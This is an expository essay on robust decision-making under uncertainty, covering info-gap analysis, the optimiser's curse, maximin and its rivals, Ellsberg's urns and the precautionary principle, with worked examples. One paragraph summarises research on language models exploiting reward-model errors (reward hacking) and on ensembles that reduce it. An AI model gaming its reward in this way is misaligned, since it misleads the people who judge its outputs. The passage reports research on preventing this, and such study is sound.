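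In Sniedovich's example, an investor splits money between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the best guess is that the assets will be worth 16 and 14, info-gap puts 60% in the first. If the guess is 20 and 20, it splits the money evenly. As the guess moves from (10, 20) to (20, 10), the share in the first asset rises from 0% to 100%, so a planner who has little confidence in the guess should also doubt the split.

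Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because the sets usually grow without limit. He argues that the guess doesn't have to be right, since the method measures how wrong it can be before the design fails. That is useful to know, but the result still depends on the guess, and Ben-Haim agrees that changing the guess usually changes the decision.

The better defence is a set of results that Ben-Haim calls proxy theorems. They show that, under certain conditions, any change to a design that increases its robustness also increases its probability of success, even though nobody knows that probability. The water example meets such conditions because each design copes with every drought up to some severity. The design that copes with the more severe drought is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities. With two or more uncertain quantities, a design may fail close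 to the guess in one unlikely direction and succeed everywhere else, so it can have low robustness but a high probability of success.

In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues studied a real water system in Sussex, in southern England. They combined 72 supply scenarios with 4 demand scenarios and ranked each kind by severity. Their info-gap analysis started from the middle of both rankings and spread outwards until the plan failed in every direction. The alternative, a global search, counted the scenarios in which a plan succeeded.

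The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. If a plan failed in one scenario, its successes in scenarios ranked as more severe did not count, even though some of those scenarios were easier for that plan. Raising info-gap robustness from zero to 2% cost more than £60 million because some difficult scenarios lay close to the starting point.

However, when Roach and colleagues repeated the analysis from a milder and a more severe starting guess, the cheapest plans changed noticeably only at robustness levels below 50%. A plan that succeeds in most of the 288 scenarios has to cover all three starting points anyway. Sniedovich's objection is strongest where the possible futures extend far beyond those that any design can survive.

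### The optimiser's curse

An optimiser tends to pick designs that the simulator overrates. Rerunning the winner with new random numbers removes the luck that helped it win, but any error the simulator makes about that design recurs in every run. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler named the tendency for the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated the optimiser's curse, and showed that it arises even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average to zero.

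Suppose ten designs each have a true payoff of 50, and the simulator's error for each design has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 57.7 on average, so a planner who picks that design expects about 57.7 and gets 50. With 1,000 designs, the highest estimate averages about 66. The planner gets less than expected but loses nothing by the choice, because the designs are equally good.

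The optimiser's curse can lead to a worse choice when the simulator is less accurate for some designs than for others. Suppose five familiar designs have a true payoff of 60 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 2, while five unfamiliar designs have a true payoff of 55 and errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate averages 62.3 among the familiar designs and 66.6 among the unfamiliar ones. An optimiser that picks the highest estimate will choose an unfamiliar design 73% of the time, losing 5 points of true payoff each time it does.

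Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about what designs of that kind usually achieve. Less accurate estimates move further towards the prior. If the planner expects payoffs of about 57.5, give or take 5, the estimate of 66.6 falls to 59.3, while the familiar design's estimate falls only from 62.3 to 61.7 and is now the higher of the two.

A pessimistic objective can have a similar effect without a prior if the planner has several simulators that disagree. The next table shows results for five simulators with independent errors of the same sizes as before. The last column adds a shared error that makes all five overstate the payoff of every unfamiliar design by 15.

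| Score for each design | Chance of choosing an unfamiliar design | The same, with a shared error of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one simulator | 73% | Over 99% |
| Mean of five simulators | 37% | Over 99% |
| Lowest of five simulators | 2% | 96% |

The lowest estimate works well in the middle column because the simulators disagree most about the unfamiliar designs, so taking the minimum lowers the scores of those designs by about 12 points on average and those of the familiar ones by about 2. If the simulators were equally inaccurate about every design, taking the minimum would lower every score by the same amount and give no protection. It would also be a worse guide than the mean, because the lowest of five estimates varies about 50% more from one set of simulators to the next.

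In the last column, the simulators disagree as much as before, but their disagreement doesn't reveal the mistake they share. Simulators that use the same groundwater data or the same equations are likely to share mistakes, and adding a sixth of the same kind won't expose them. To detect these mistakes, a planner needs measurements or a simulator built on different assumptions.

### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

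Robotics offers a more direct test, because engineers train controllers in simulation and then run them on real robots that the simulator models imperfectly. EPOpt, an algorithm published by Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues in 2016, trains a controller on many simulated versions of a robot with different masses, friction and joint properties. In each round, it runs the controller on a sample of these simulated robots and learns only from the worst tenth of the runs, so its objective is a tail average.

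The main test was a simulated one-legged hopper. Controllers trained on a single body often fell over when the torso was slightly heavier or lighter. EPOpt's controller hopped well across the whole range of torso masses, from 3 to 9, and coped with a wider range of bodies than a controller trained on the average of all the runs.

Another experiment tested a controller outside its uncertainty set. The researchers varied friction and joint properties in training but kept the torso mass at 6, then tested the controller on other masses. It still coped with a broad range of them, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. No guarantee covered those masses, so the caution learned from varying friction and joint properties had carried over to changes in mass. However, the tests used the same physics simulator as training, so any errors in how it modelled contact with the ground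 were present in both. The result is evidence that tail training produces controllers that tolerate wrong parameters, but it does not show how well they cope with wrong physics.

### Several reward models, one mistake

Developers of language models face the optimiser's curse when they train on human preferences. They first fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then train the language model to score well on it. With enough training, the language model finds responses that the reward model overrates. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tried using five reward models at once, scoring each response by the mean of the five, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty on their variance. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. When the system generated many responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the minimum and the variance penalty almost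 eliminated the exploitation of reward model errors and raised the score given by the larger model by up to 70%. Under reinforcement learning they reduced this exploitation, and preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members had different random starting points in pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. For example, all their members overrated answers laid out as lists, so the language model learned to write more lists even when scored by the minimum.

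## What are the arguments for and against maximin in decision theory?

Simulations can show how much average performance a planner gives up by protecting against the worst case, but not whether a rational planner should accept that loss. Decision theorists approach that question by writing down conditions that any sensible rule should meet, then checking which rules meet them. John Milnor did this for choices under ignorance, in which the planner can list the scenarios but doesn't know how likely each one is. In work published in 1954, he showed that no rule meets all the conditions, although each condition looks reasonable on its own.

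### Six conditions that can't all hold

Six of the conditions are enough to cause the conflict:

- **Ordering:** the rule ranks all the designs, without cycles.
- **New options:** adding a design to the list doesn't change how the others rank against each other.
- **Symmetry:** the names and order of the scenarios make no difference.
- **Domination:** a design that does better in every scenario ranks higher.
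- **Uniform shift:** adding the same amount to every design's payoff in one scenario doesn't change the ranking.
- **Duplication:** listing a scenario twice doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose two designs have payoffs (8, 2) and (5, 5) in two scenarios. Subtracting 5 from both payoffs in scenario 1 and 2 from both payoffs in scenario 2 leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). These differ only in which scenario has the payoff of 3, so they tie by symmetry, and the original designs tie by the uniform-shift condition. The same steps work for any two designs with equal totals, and domination then puts a design with a higher total ahead. Only the equal-weight average therefore satisfies the first five conditions, a theorem of Milnor's that Maskin (1979) restates in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. But the average fails the sixth condition, because listing scenario 2 twice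 gives (8, 2, 2) and (5, 5, 5), whose totals of 12 and 15 break the tie.

In the lecture slides *Decision-making under ignorance*, Cordone (2024) checks the familiar decision rules against a similar list of conditions. All the rules satisfy ordering, symmetry and domination, and each fails one of the other three.

| Rule | New options | Uniform shift | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Meets | Breaks | Meets |
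| Hurwicz | Meets | Breaks | Meets |
| Equal-weight average | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Minimax regret | Breaks | Meets | Meets |

The water table illustrates each failure. Suppose the government promises the town compensation worth 70 in a drought, whichever design the town builds.

| Design | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4, plus 70 | Worst payoff before | Worst payoff after |
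|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 115 | 45 | 70 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 120 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 40 |

Maximin switches from C to A, although the gap between them hasn't changed in any scenario and C still beats A by 40 in the drought. The average still favours A because it rises by 17.5 for every design. A defender of maximin can reply that the compensation matters because no design now leaves the town in serious trouble. That reply is persuasive if a payoff of 10 means people go without water. But if the payoffs already measure how bad that is, the planner is counting the harm twice.

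Without the compensation, if an analyst splits the drought into one that begins in spring and one that begins in autumn, with the same payoffs in each, the equal-weight averages become 58 for A, 63 for B, 53 for C and 40 for D. The choice based on averages then switches from A to B, while C is still the maximin choice. The split wouldn't matter if the town knew that the drought had a one-in-four chance, since the two versions would share that probability. The problem arises when an analyst sets probabilities by counting the listed scenarios, which is easy to do by accident when software generates them.

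B is the minimax regret choice in the original table. Adding a fifth design, H, with a payoff of 130 in scenario 1 and 0 in the other three changes the choice to A, even though hardly anyone would build H. H raises the best payoff in scenario 1, so B's largest regret grows from 20 to 50, while A's stays at 40.

A tail average with equal weights fails in two ways. The mean over the worst half of outcomes selects B in the original table, but it selects A after the compensation and C after the drought is split.

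### Does duplication count against the average?

Opponents of the equal-weight average often treat its failure on duplication as enough reason to reject it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible rule has the same defect, so the objection would rule them all out. The argument slightly strengthens the domination condition so that a design also ranks higher if it does better in one scenario and no worse in any other.

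Two designs that score (2, 1) and (1, 2) across two scenarios tie by symmetry. If duplicating a scenario makes no difference, they must still tie when the second scenario is split in two, which gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). By symmetry, (1, 2, 2) also ties with (2, 2, 1). So (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1), although the latter scores higher in the middle scenario and the same in the others.

Maximin avoids the contradiction only by accepting that tie, the same weakness that let an optimiser return the original design C instead of an improved version. Comparing second-worst payoffs when the worst are equal fixes this weakness, but the ranking then depends again on how the scenarios are listed. The designs (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie under this rule, but splitting the second scenario in two turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and the rule then prefers (1, 2, 2). Gustafsson concludes that everyone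 who chooses under ignorance faces the problem of how to divide the world into scenarios. One possible answer is to separate two scenarios only if some conceivable option would turn out differently in them, but Gustafsson expects this to produce an enormous number of scenarios.

### The case for maximin from the conditions

The M-Phi blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) simplifies a theorem of Leonid Hurwicz, which shows that symmetry and duplication, together with ordering and a weak form of domination, leave only rules that depend on a design's best and worst payoffs. By duplication, a design that pays (10, 100, 100) is equivalent to one that pays (10, 100). By symmetry, that is equivalent to (100, 10), which duplication expands to (100, 10, 10). Any design with the same extremes lies between (10, 100, 100) and (100, 10, 10), so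 it ties with both. Design A, with payoffs of 100, 90, 80 and 10, would therefore rank no higher than a design that pays 100 in scenario 1 and 10 in the other three.

Getting from there to maximin requires one more condition, which Milnor called convexity: if two designs tie, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. Designs with payoffs (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) tie by symmetry. A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (0, 50, 50), so halving the best payoff to 50 does not make a design worse. Repeating the step brings the best payoff as close to zero as one likes, and with a continuity condition, only the worst payoff matters.

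So someone who accepts symmetry, duplication and a liking for hedges has a real argument for maximin, provided that no information separates the scenarios and that payoffs are comparable across them. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give the example of a firm facing a recession or a boom, where every possible recession payoff is below every possible boom payoff. Milnor's conditions then allow maximin, but they also allow a rule based only on the boom payoffs. Symmetry has no effect here because no option can swap a recession payoff for a boom payoff. The theorem still holds if the ranges overlap and the rule meets one further condition on mixing options with a sure payoff. The ranges do overlap in the water example, where the drought payoffs run from 10 to 50 and the others from 40 to 100.

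### Savage's objection

The statistician Leonard Savage criticised Wald's rule in 1951 as far too pessimistic. If one design scores 0 in the first scenario and 100 in the second, and another design scores 1 in both, maximin chooses the second design. Yet that design has the higher mean only if the first scenario's probability is above 99%. Savage's alternative, minimax regret, chooses the first design because its largest regret is 1, compared with 99 for the second design.

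Defenders reply that most people who find the maximin choice absurd are assuming that the second scenario has at least a modest chance of happening. In Wald's problem, as Sniedovich stresses, the planner has no such information. Someone who knows that the good scenario isn't a remote fluke should use a rule that takes that evidence into account. The rival theory, expected utility, averages the value of outcomes using the decision-maker's own probabilities. The economist Ken Binmore points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply that theory outside a small world, roughly one in which the decision-maker can foresee every relevant possibility.

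This answer defends maximin only when the planner has no information about how likely each scenario is. A planner with a simulator usually has rainfall records, engineering judgement or at least a rough sense of which scenarios are far-fetched, and maximin makes no use of any of it. Even for a planner with no such information, giving up 99 to secure 1, as maximin requires in Savage's example, is hard to defend.

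### Ellsberg's urns

Most planners are somewhere between knowing all the probabilities and knowing nothing about them. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) studies this situation with two thought experiments. In the simpler one, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour they bet on, they would rather draw from the first urn. No probabilities fit those choices, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, black must be more likely.

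The other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A winning bet pays $100. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". They usually choose red first and "black or yellow" second. The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to both, so this switch violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Ellsberg notes that the principle corresponds closely to Milnor's uniform-shift condition, which maximin violates.

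Maximin doesn't explain the choices either. All four bets might pay nothing and all four might pay $100, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank them equally. Minimax regret also fails, because adding the same prize to both bets in a pair leaves every regret unchanged.

Ellsberg's proposal is to score each option by

ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff on any reasonable estimate),

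where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the decision-maker's confidence in the best estimate. Ellsberg's worked example uses a prize worth 6 units and ρ = ¼. The best estimate is that the three colours are equally likely.

| Bet | Expected payoff, best estimate | Lowest reasonable expected payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

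The scores match the usual choices. In the water problem, suppose the best estimate of the drought's probability is 0.25, but anything from 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable. Design A's expected payoff is 70 on the best estimate and 50 at worst, while design B's is 67.5 and 60. The rule chooses B unless ρ is above 0.8.

An advocate of Savage's axioms would say that giving extra weight to the worst case counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines the reply that the estimate rests on very little information, and that when the stakes are high it is sensible to ask how much one might expect to lose if it is wrong. His evidence that people choose this way was informal, coming from colleagues and acquaintances rather than a controlled experiment. But many of them, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked, kept to their choices after seeing the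 conflict with the axioms. Their persistence doesn't show that they are right, and Ellsberg leaves that question open.

### The worst of several priors

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this kind of caution from axioms. They kept most of the usual ones: the decision-maker ranks all options without cycles, small changes in the options don't cause jumps in the ranking, and an option that is at least as good in every scenario is at least as good overall. They weakened one other axiom and added a new one.

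The weakened axiom is independence. In its full form, mixing two options with the same third option can't reverse someone's preference between them. Ellsberg's urn shows why a cautious person might object. Suppose they prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and each bet is then mixed with a bet on yellow by tossing a coin. The black-and-yellow mixture wins with probability one third whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. The red-and-yellow mixture wins with a probability anywhere between one sixth and one half, so the preference can reasonably reverse. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option is a sure outcome, which can't hedge anything.

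The added axiom, uncertainty aversion, is essentially Milnor's convexity condition: if a person is indifferent between two options, a coin toss between them must be at least as good as either. Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions, or priors, and scored each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. This is the distributionally robust objective, with payoffs converted into utilities and the set U derived from a person's preferences instead of chosen by an analyst.

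Wald's rule judges an action by its payoff in the worst scenario, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's judges it by its expected payoff under the worst prior in a set U. Gilboa and Schmeidler drop Milnor's symmetry and duplication conditions, so evidence can distinguish the scenarios and shrink U. In the water table, their rule chooses B only if the highest drought probability in U is above 0.3, and C only if it is above 0.8. In Savage's example, it chooses the safe payment of 1 only if U includes a prior that puts more than 99% on the bad scenario.

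Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that this rule, which evaluates each option only by the worst prior in a set, still gives the most extreme priors too much influence. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well if markets work as textbooks assume, and about equally badly if markets fail severely, but one does much better in moderately imperfect markets. The rule may choose the other policy because of a tiny advantage at the extreme. Shrinking the set of priors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the smaller set still has extremes.

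### Changing plans when news arrives

Caution of this kind can also make people reverse their plans. Suppose someone holds the bet on "red or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn but prefers "black or yellow", so they pay $1 to swap. The experimenter then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, they win $100. If it isn't, they now hold a bet on black but prefer red, so they pay another $1 to swap back. Either way, they end up with $1 or $2 less than the original bet would have paid. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates probabilities in the standard way can't lose money like this.

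One reply is that a person who sees the second swap coming will refuse the first, which avoids the loss but means turning down a bet they prefer. Another is to make the first swap and keep to the plan, because "black or yellow" was attractive as a package that wins two thirds of the time, and the announcement breaks up the package. But the person then has to act against their current preference, as Lim and Park's drug regulator would if it approved a drug it no longer wanted to approve.

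In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a third solution, enlarging the set of priors until the plans are consistent. The enlarged set must combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red given that the ball isn't yellow. In the urn, the first runs from 0 to 2/3 and the second from 1/3 to 1. Pairing 2/3 with 1/3 makes the overall probability of red only 1/9, although the person knows that a third of the balls are red. "Black or yellow" could now have no chance of winning, so the person prefers "red or yellow" from the start. Their plans are consistent, but only because the set includes priors they know are false.

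The problem matters more for designs that can be revised repeatedly. A town that builds one reservoir and can't alter it has few chances to reverse its decisions, whereas managers who revise an operating policy every year, using a new worst case each time, can undo their earlier precautions at a cost.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known argument over maximin took place in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they should compare the options by their worst outcomes. Rawls thought this made sense when people have no sound basis for probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might lead to. He didn't recommend it for everyday choices.

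The economist John Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. In one of his examples, a person in New York with a dull, badly paid job gets a much better offer in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so it favours staying in New York, however safe flying is. Harsanyi thought that people who don't know their place in society should treat every place as equally likely and maximise average utility.

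The New York example doesn't meet Rawls's first condition, because airlines have crash statistics. Harsanyi's stronger argument concerns the other two conditions. If the choosers care little about gains above some level and dread falling below it, the payoffs should reflect this. Maximising the average payoff can then lead to C without maximin, as it did in the table about water when running out killed people.

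On the first condition, Rawls thought equal probabilities had no better basis than any others, and he objected in a 1974 reply that they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. This is the duplication problem again, and Gustafsson's theorem suggests that avoiding it has drawbacks for Rawls too. His other two conditions also support something milder than maximin. If a payoff of 45 in the drought is acceptable, B has no outcome that the town could hardly accept, and the town has no reason to give up B's better results for 5 more points of security. The conditions justify a minimum acceptable payoff, with some other rule for choosing among the designs that meet it.

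### Sims on model uncertainty

Economists have had the same dispute over economic policy. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted methods from control engineering for a policymaker who has one model of the economy and fears that it is somewhat wrong. The policymaker uses a distributionally robust objective whose set contains every model within a certain distance of the original.

In 2001, the economist Christopher Sims criticised this use of minimax. He argued that it violates the sure-thing principle, so it can't be a model of fully rational behaviour. He thought the policymaker should check whether the least favourable distribution behind the worst-case policy is believable and, if it isn't, write down a better one. He also worried that searching for the worst case among models close to the original could distract people from larger errors that all those models share.

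Hansen and Sargent answer that the policymaker uses the worst-case model without believing it, to find a policy that still works when the original model is wrong in ways nobody can specify. Someone who can't specify the alternatives can't put a prior on them either. To exclude absurd possibilities, they limit the set to models that are hard to distinguish from the original using the available data. They measure this by the detection error probability, which is the chance that a statistical test between the two models picks the wrong one.

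Suppose the town has 40 years of records and its model puts the chance of drought at 25% each year, while a rival model puts it at 40%. A likelihood ratio test favours the rival if the records contain 13 or more drought years. The test wrongly favours the rival 18% of the time when the original model is true, and wrongly favours the original 13% of the time when the rival is true. The detection error probability is the average of the two, about 15%. If the town keeps every model with a detection error probability of at least 15%, drought probabilities up to about 40% stay in the set, and the worst-case choice is B.

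This answers Sims's first worry reasonably well, since the town could publicly defend its belief in a 40% chance of drought. It does little to address the second, because forty years of rainfall records contain no information about a chemical spill, and no limit based on them will bring the spill into the set.

### Good enough in most futures

Analysts who advise on long-term policy often reject both averaging and maximin. Those who use Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, simulate many possible futures and look for strategies that do acceptably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad call the underlying rule robust satisficing, and ask whether it is a rival to expected utility or a rule of thumb for getting good results.

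To be justified as a rule of thumb, the rule needs a record of success. Mogensen and Thorstad find very little evidence of one, because the method is recent and the policies it supports play out over decades. Forecasting methods have certainly failed in deeply uncertain situations, but those failures don't favour this alternative over any other. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore argue that if the rule is attractive, it must be because it seems right in principle.

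As a principle, robust satisficing has a problem with the word "most". Saying that a strategy succeeds in most futures requires a way of measuring how many futures there are, and such a measure looks like a probability distribution, as operations researchers noticed in 1972. Counting acceptable outcomes gives the same ranking as an equal-weight average in which acceptable outcomes score 1 and all others score 0. On that reading, robust satisficing is expected utility with equal probabilities and a very crude payoff.

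Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the rule might avoid the problem if it counts probability distributions instead of futures. Exactly one future will happen, so a measure over futures behaves like a probability. But some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, no single distribution is the correct one. On that view, the distributions in the set aren't rival candidates for the truth, and a measure over them needn't be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this may not persuade everyone, partly because advocates of Robust Decision Making often describe the true probabilities as unknown, which implies that they exist.

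They also use a voting analogy to defend "good enough" over "best", treating each plausible distribution as a voter. Under Starr's original domain criterion, each voter backs the option with the highest expected payoff. If every drought probability from 0 to 1 has equal weight, A gets 30% of the vote, B 50% and C 20%. Suppose there is also a near-copy of B with a mean payoff of 74.45 − 29p, where p is the probability of drought. The copy does slightly better than B when drought is likely and slightly worse when it isn't. B then gets about 25% of the vote and the copy about 26%, so A wins. Under satisficing, each voter approves of every option that is good enough, so B loses no votes to the copy.

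That protection requires a fixed threshold. Robust Decision Making usually judges a strategy by its regret, which can change when new options are added. Mogensen and Thorstad think it should use an absolute standard instead. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it.

The result then depends heavily on the threshold. With a minimum mean payoff of 70, A passes for the widest range of drought probabilities. At 60, B does, and at 50, C passes for every drought probability. Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion. They say the strongest remaining obstacle is that other voting systems may do as well as approval voting without needing a threshold.

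## When is a worst-case objective worth its cost?

The axioms of decision theory leave the choice of objective open, but a planner comparing two particular designs can often settle it with a short calculation. Let g be the payoff that the more cautious design gives up in ordinary conditions, and l the payoff it saves in the bad scenario. If the bad scenario has probability p, caution gains pl on average and loses (1 − p)g. It therefore pays when

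p > g/(g + l).

In the water table, design A's mean payoff over the three ordinary scenarios is 90 and design C's is 55, so g is 35. In the drought, C's payoff is 50 and A's is 10, so l is 40. C has the higher average when the drought's probability is above 35/75, or about 47%. If A's drought payoff were −1,000, perhaps because people would have to leave the town, the threshold would be 35/1,085, or about 3%.

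Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on which two designs the planner compares. At a drought probability of 50%, C beats A, but B beats both. It is therefore safer to test each increase in caution separately, which gives the earlier thresholds of 30% for moving from A to B and 80% for moving from B to C. If A's drought payoff is −1,000, the first threshold falls to 1.4%, but the second stays at 80% because A's payoff doesn't affect the choice between B and C.

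### When the probability is only a range

A more severe disaster lowers the threshold, which makes it harder to show from evidence that the disaster's probability is below it. Suppose the scenarios describe single years and the town has 40 years of records with no severe drought. By the reasoning behind the 59-run rule, those records rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above 7.2%. That is enough to reject C when the threshold is 47%, but when it is 3%, the town would need about 92 years without a severe drought.

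Often the planner knows only that the probability lies between two values. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the choice is clear. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this situation bounded uncertainty. He gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which benefit is likely, but the regulation is worth having because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost.

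If the range includes the threshold, the planner can compare the two possible mistakes. B's average exceeds A's by 50p − 15. Suppose p is between 20% and 60%. Building B when p is 20% loses 5 points, and building A when p is 60% loses 15, so B risks the smaller loss. Because the difference between the averages is linear in p, comparing the two mistakes always gives the same answer as acting on the middle of the range, which is 40% here. For rare disasters, this means the upper end of the range practically determines the decision, since the middle of a range from one in a million to one in ten is about 5%.

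Sunstein thinks the method fails when no range is available, as with a technology that would bring $900 million in benefits but could cause a wide variety of very serious harms with unknown probabilities. The formula can still give a threshold for the decision. If the harm in dispute would cost $100 billion, a ban is better on average when the probability of that harm is above 0.9%. Experts who refuse to name a probability may be willing to say whether it is above or below one in a hundred. If they aren't, the planner needs other grounds for caution.

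### What makes caution worth more

The simplest of these is a safe option that gives up little performance. When g is close to zero, the threshold is too, and there is little need to argue about probabilities. The linear programmes that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected against small data errors were of this kind, since the protection worsened the objective by less than 1%.

Losses that can't be undone also lower the threshold, because their cost extends beyond the year in which they occur. Suppose one plant earns 100 a year but has a 1% chance each year of an accident that closes it for good, and another earns 90 a year with no such risk. Over one year, the first plant earns more on average, 99 against 90. Over 20 years the two are about equal, and over 50 years the first earns 3,910 on average and the second 4,500. Optimising the average leads to the right choice here, provided that the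 payoff includes the earnings lost in all the years after the accident.

Caution is also worth more when a decision is made only once than when it is repeated with reasonably independent outcomes. Suppose a hundred towns each choose between A and B, the four scenarios are equally likely, and each town's weather is independent of the others'. The total payoff is higher if every town chooses A than if every town chooses B with a probability of about 87%, compared with 75% for a single town. With a thousand towns, the probability is above 99.9%. But if all hundred towns have the same weather, there is a 25% chance that choosing A leaves the region 3,500 points worse off than choosing B.

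Finally, a planner may not trust the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates this reason for pessimism, known as ambiguity aversion, from risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight. Better data weaken the first reason but not the second. A town with centuries of reliable rainfall records might still choose a tail average because it cares more about bad years. A town with ten years of records has reason to use an uncertainty set of probability distributions and shrink it as records accumulate.

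### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protecting people or the environment. In his version, maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that three come from Rawls: the probabilities are unknown, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that all the outcomes under consideration must be realistic.

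Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two options. The first leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the second either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who had no idea of the probabilities would take the second, because an extra $50 matters so little compared with the risk of being shot. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

Gardiner's conditions exclude cases like Savage's example, in which plain maximin gives up 99 to secure 1. The second condition fails there unless dropping from 1 to 0 would be terrible.

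Sunstein's first objection is that a rule with such strict conditions risks being trivial. If a society can remove a possible catastrophe at almost no cost, it needs no special principle to justify doing so. The hard cases are those where protection is expensive. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that applying the rule strictly would require very large immediate spending and much higher energy prices, with more poverty and unemployment, so we can't say that people care little about what they would lose.

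Sunstein rejects another common objection, that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Someone who refuses a 0.0001% chance of disaster whatever the benefit is infinitely risk averse, but that description needs a probability, and under Gardiner's first condition there isn't one. This reply works only in cases of complete ignorance, which Sunstein considers rare in regulation. Officials can usually give at least a range, such as 1% to 5%. If the whole range is tiny, insisting on the worst case again looks like extreme risk aversion.

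Gardiner also claims that the principle matches people's intuitions about precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (*Review Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2009) argues in reply that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that such practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. This is a fair warning against looking for one formula, although a planner with a simulator still has to program some objective.

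In an earlier article, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general and describes four circumstances that make it attractive:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable but so bad that removing them still passes a cost-benefit test.
- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities.

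Optimising the average value already favours protection in the first two circumstances, and in the third if the model represents the extreme outcomes properly. Only the last circumstance is a reason to use maximin instead.

### Caution that creates other risks

Sometimes it isn't clear which option is the cautious one. The encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

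| Choice | Iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because adding iron could harm the animals and still fail to save the lake. Minimax regret favours adding iron, since its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Adding iron has the better average outcome if the probability that it would save the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%. Hansson defends the maximin choice as the precautionary one, but people who want to save the lake could also call their choice precautionary, so the label doesn't settle the question.

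Protection also uses up money that could reduce other risks. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and as many lesser ones with probabilities of up to 90%. Removing any of them is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends everything on the first catastrophic hazard or two and has nothing left for the lesser ones, even those that are very likely. A planner who optimises one reservoir or one reactor can't see this effect, because the simulator doesn't model other uses of the money, such as building a hospital. One remedy is to include the value of alternative spending in g.

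Worst-case thinking can also leave out exceptionally good outcomes. Sunstein gives the example of a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would ban it. The break-even test would ban it only if the chance of the bad outcome were above 99.5%.

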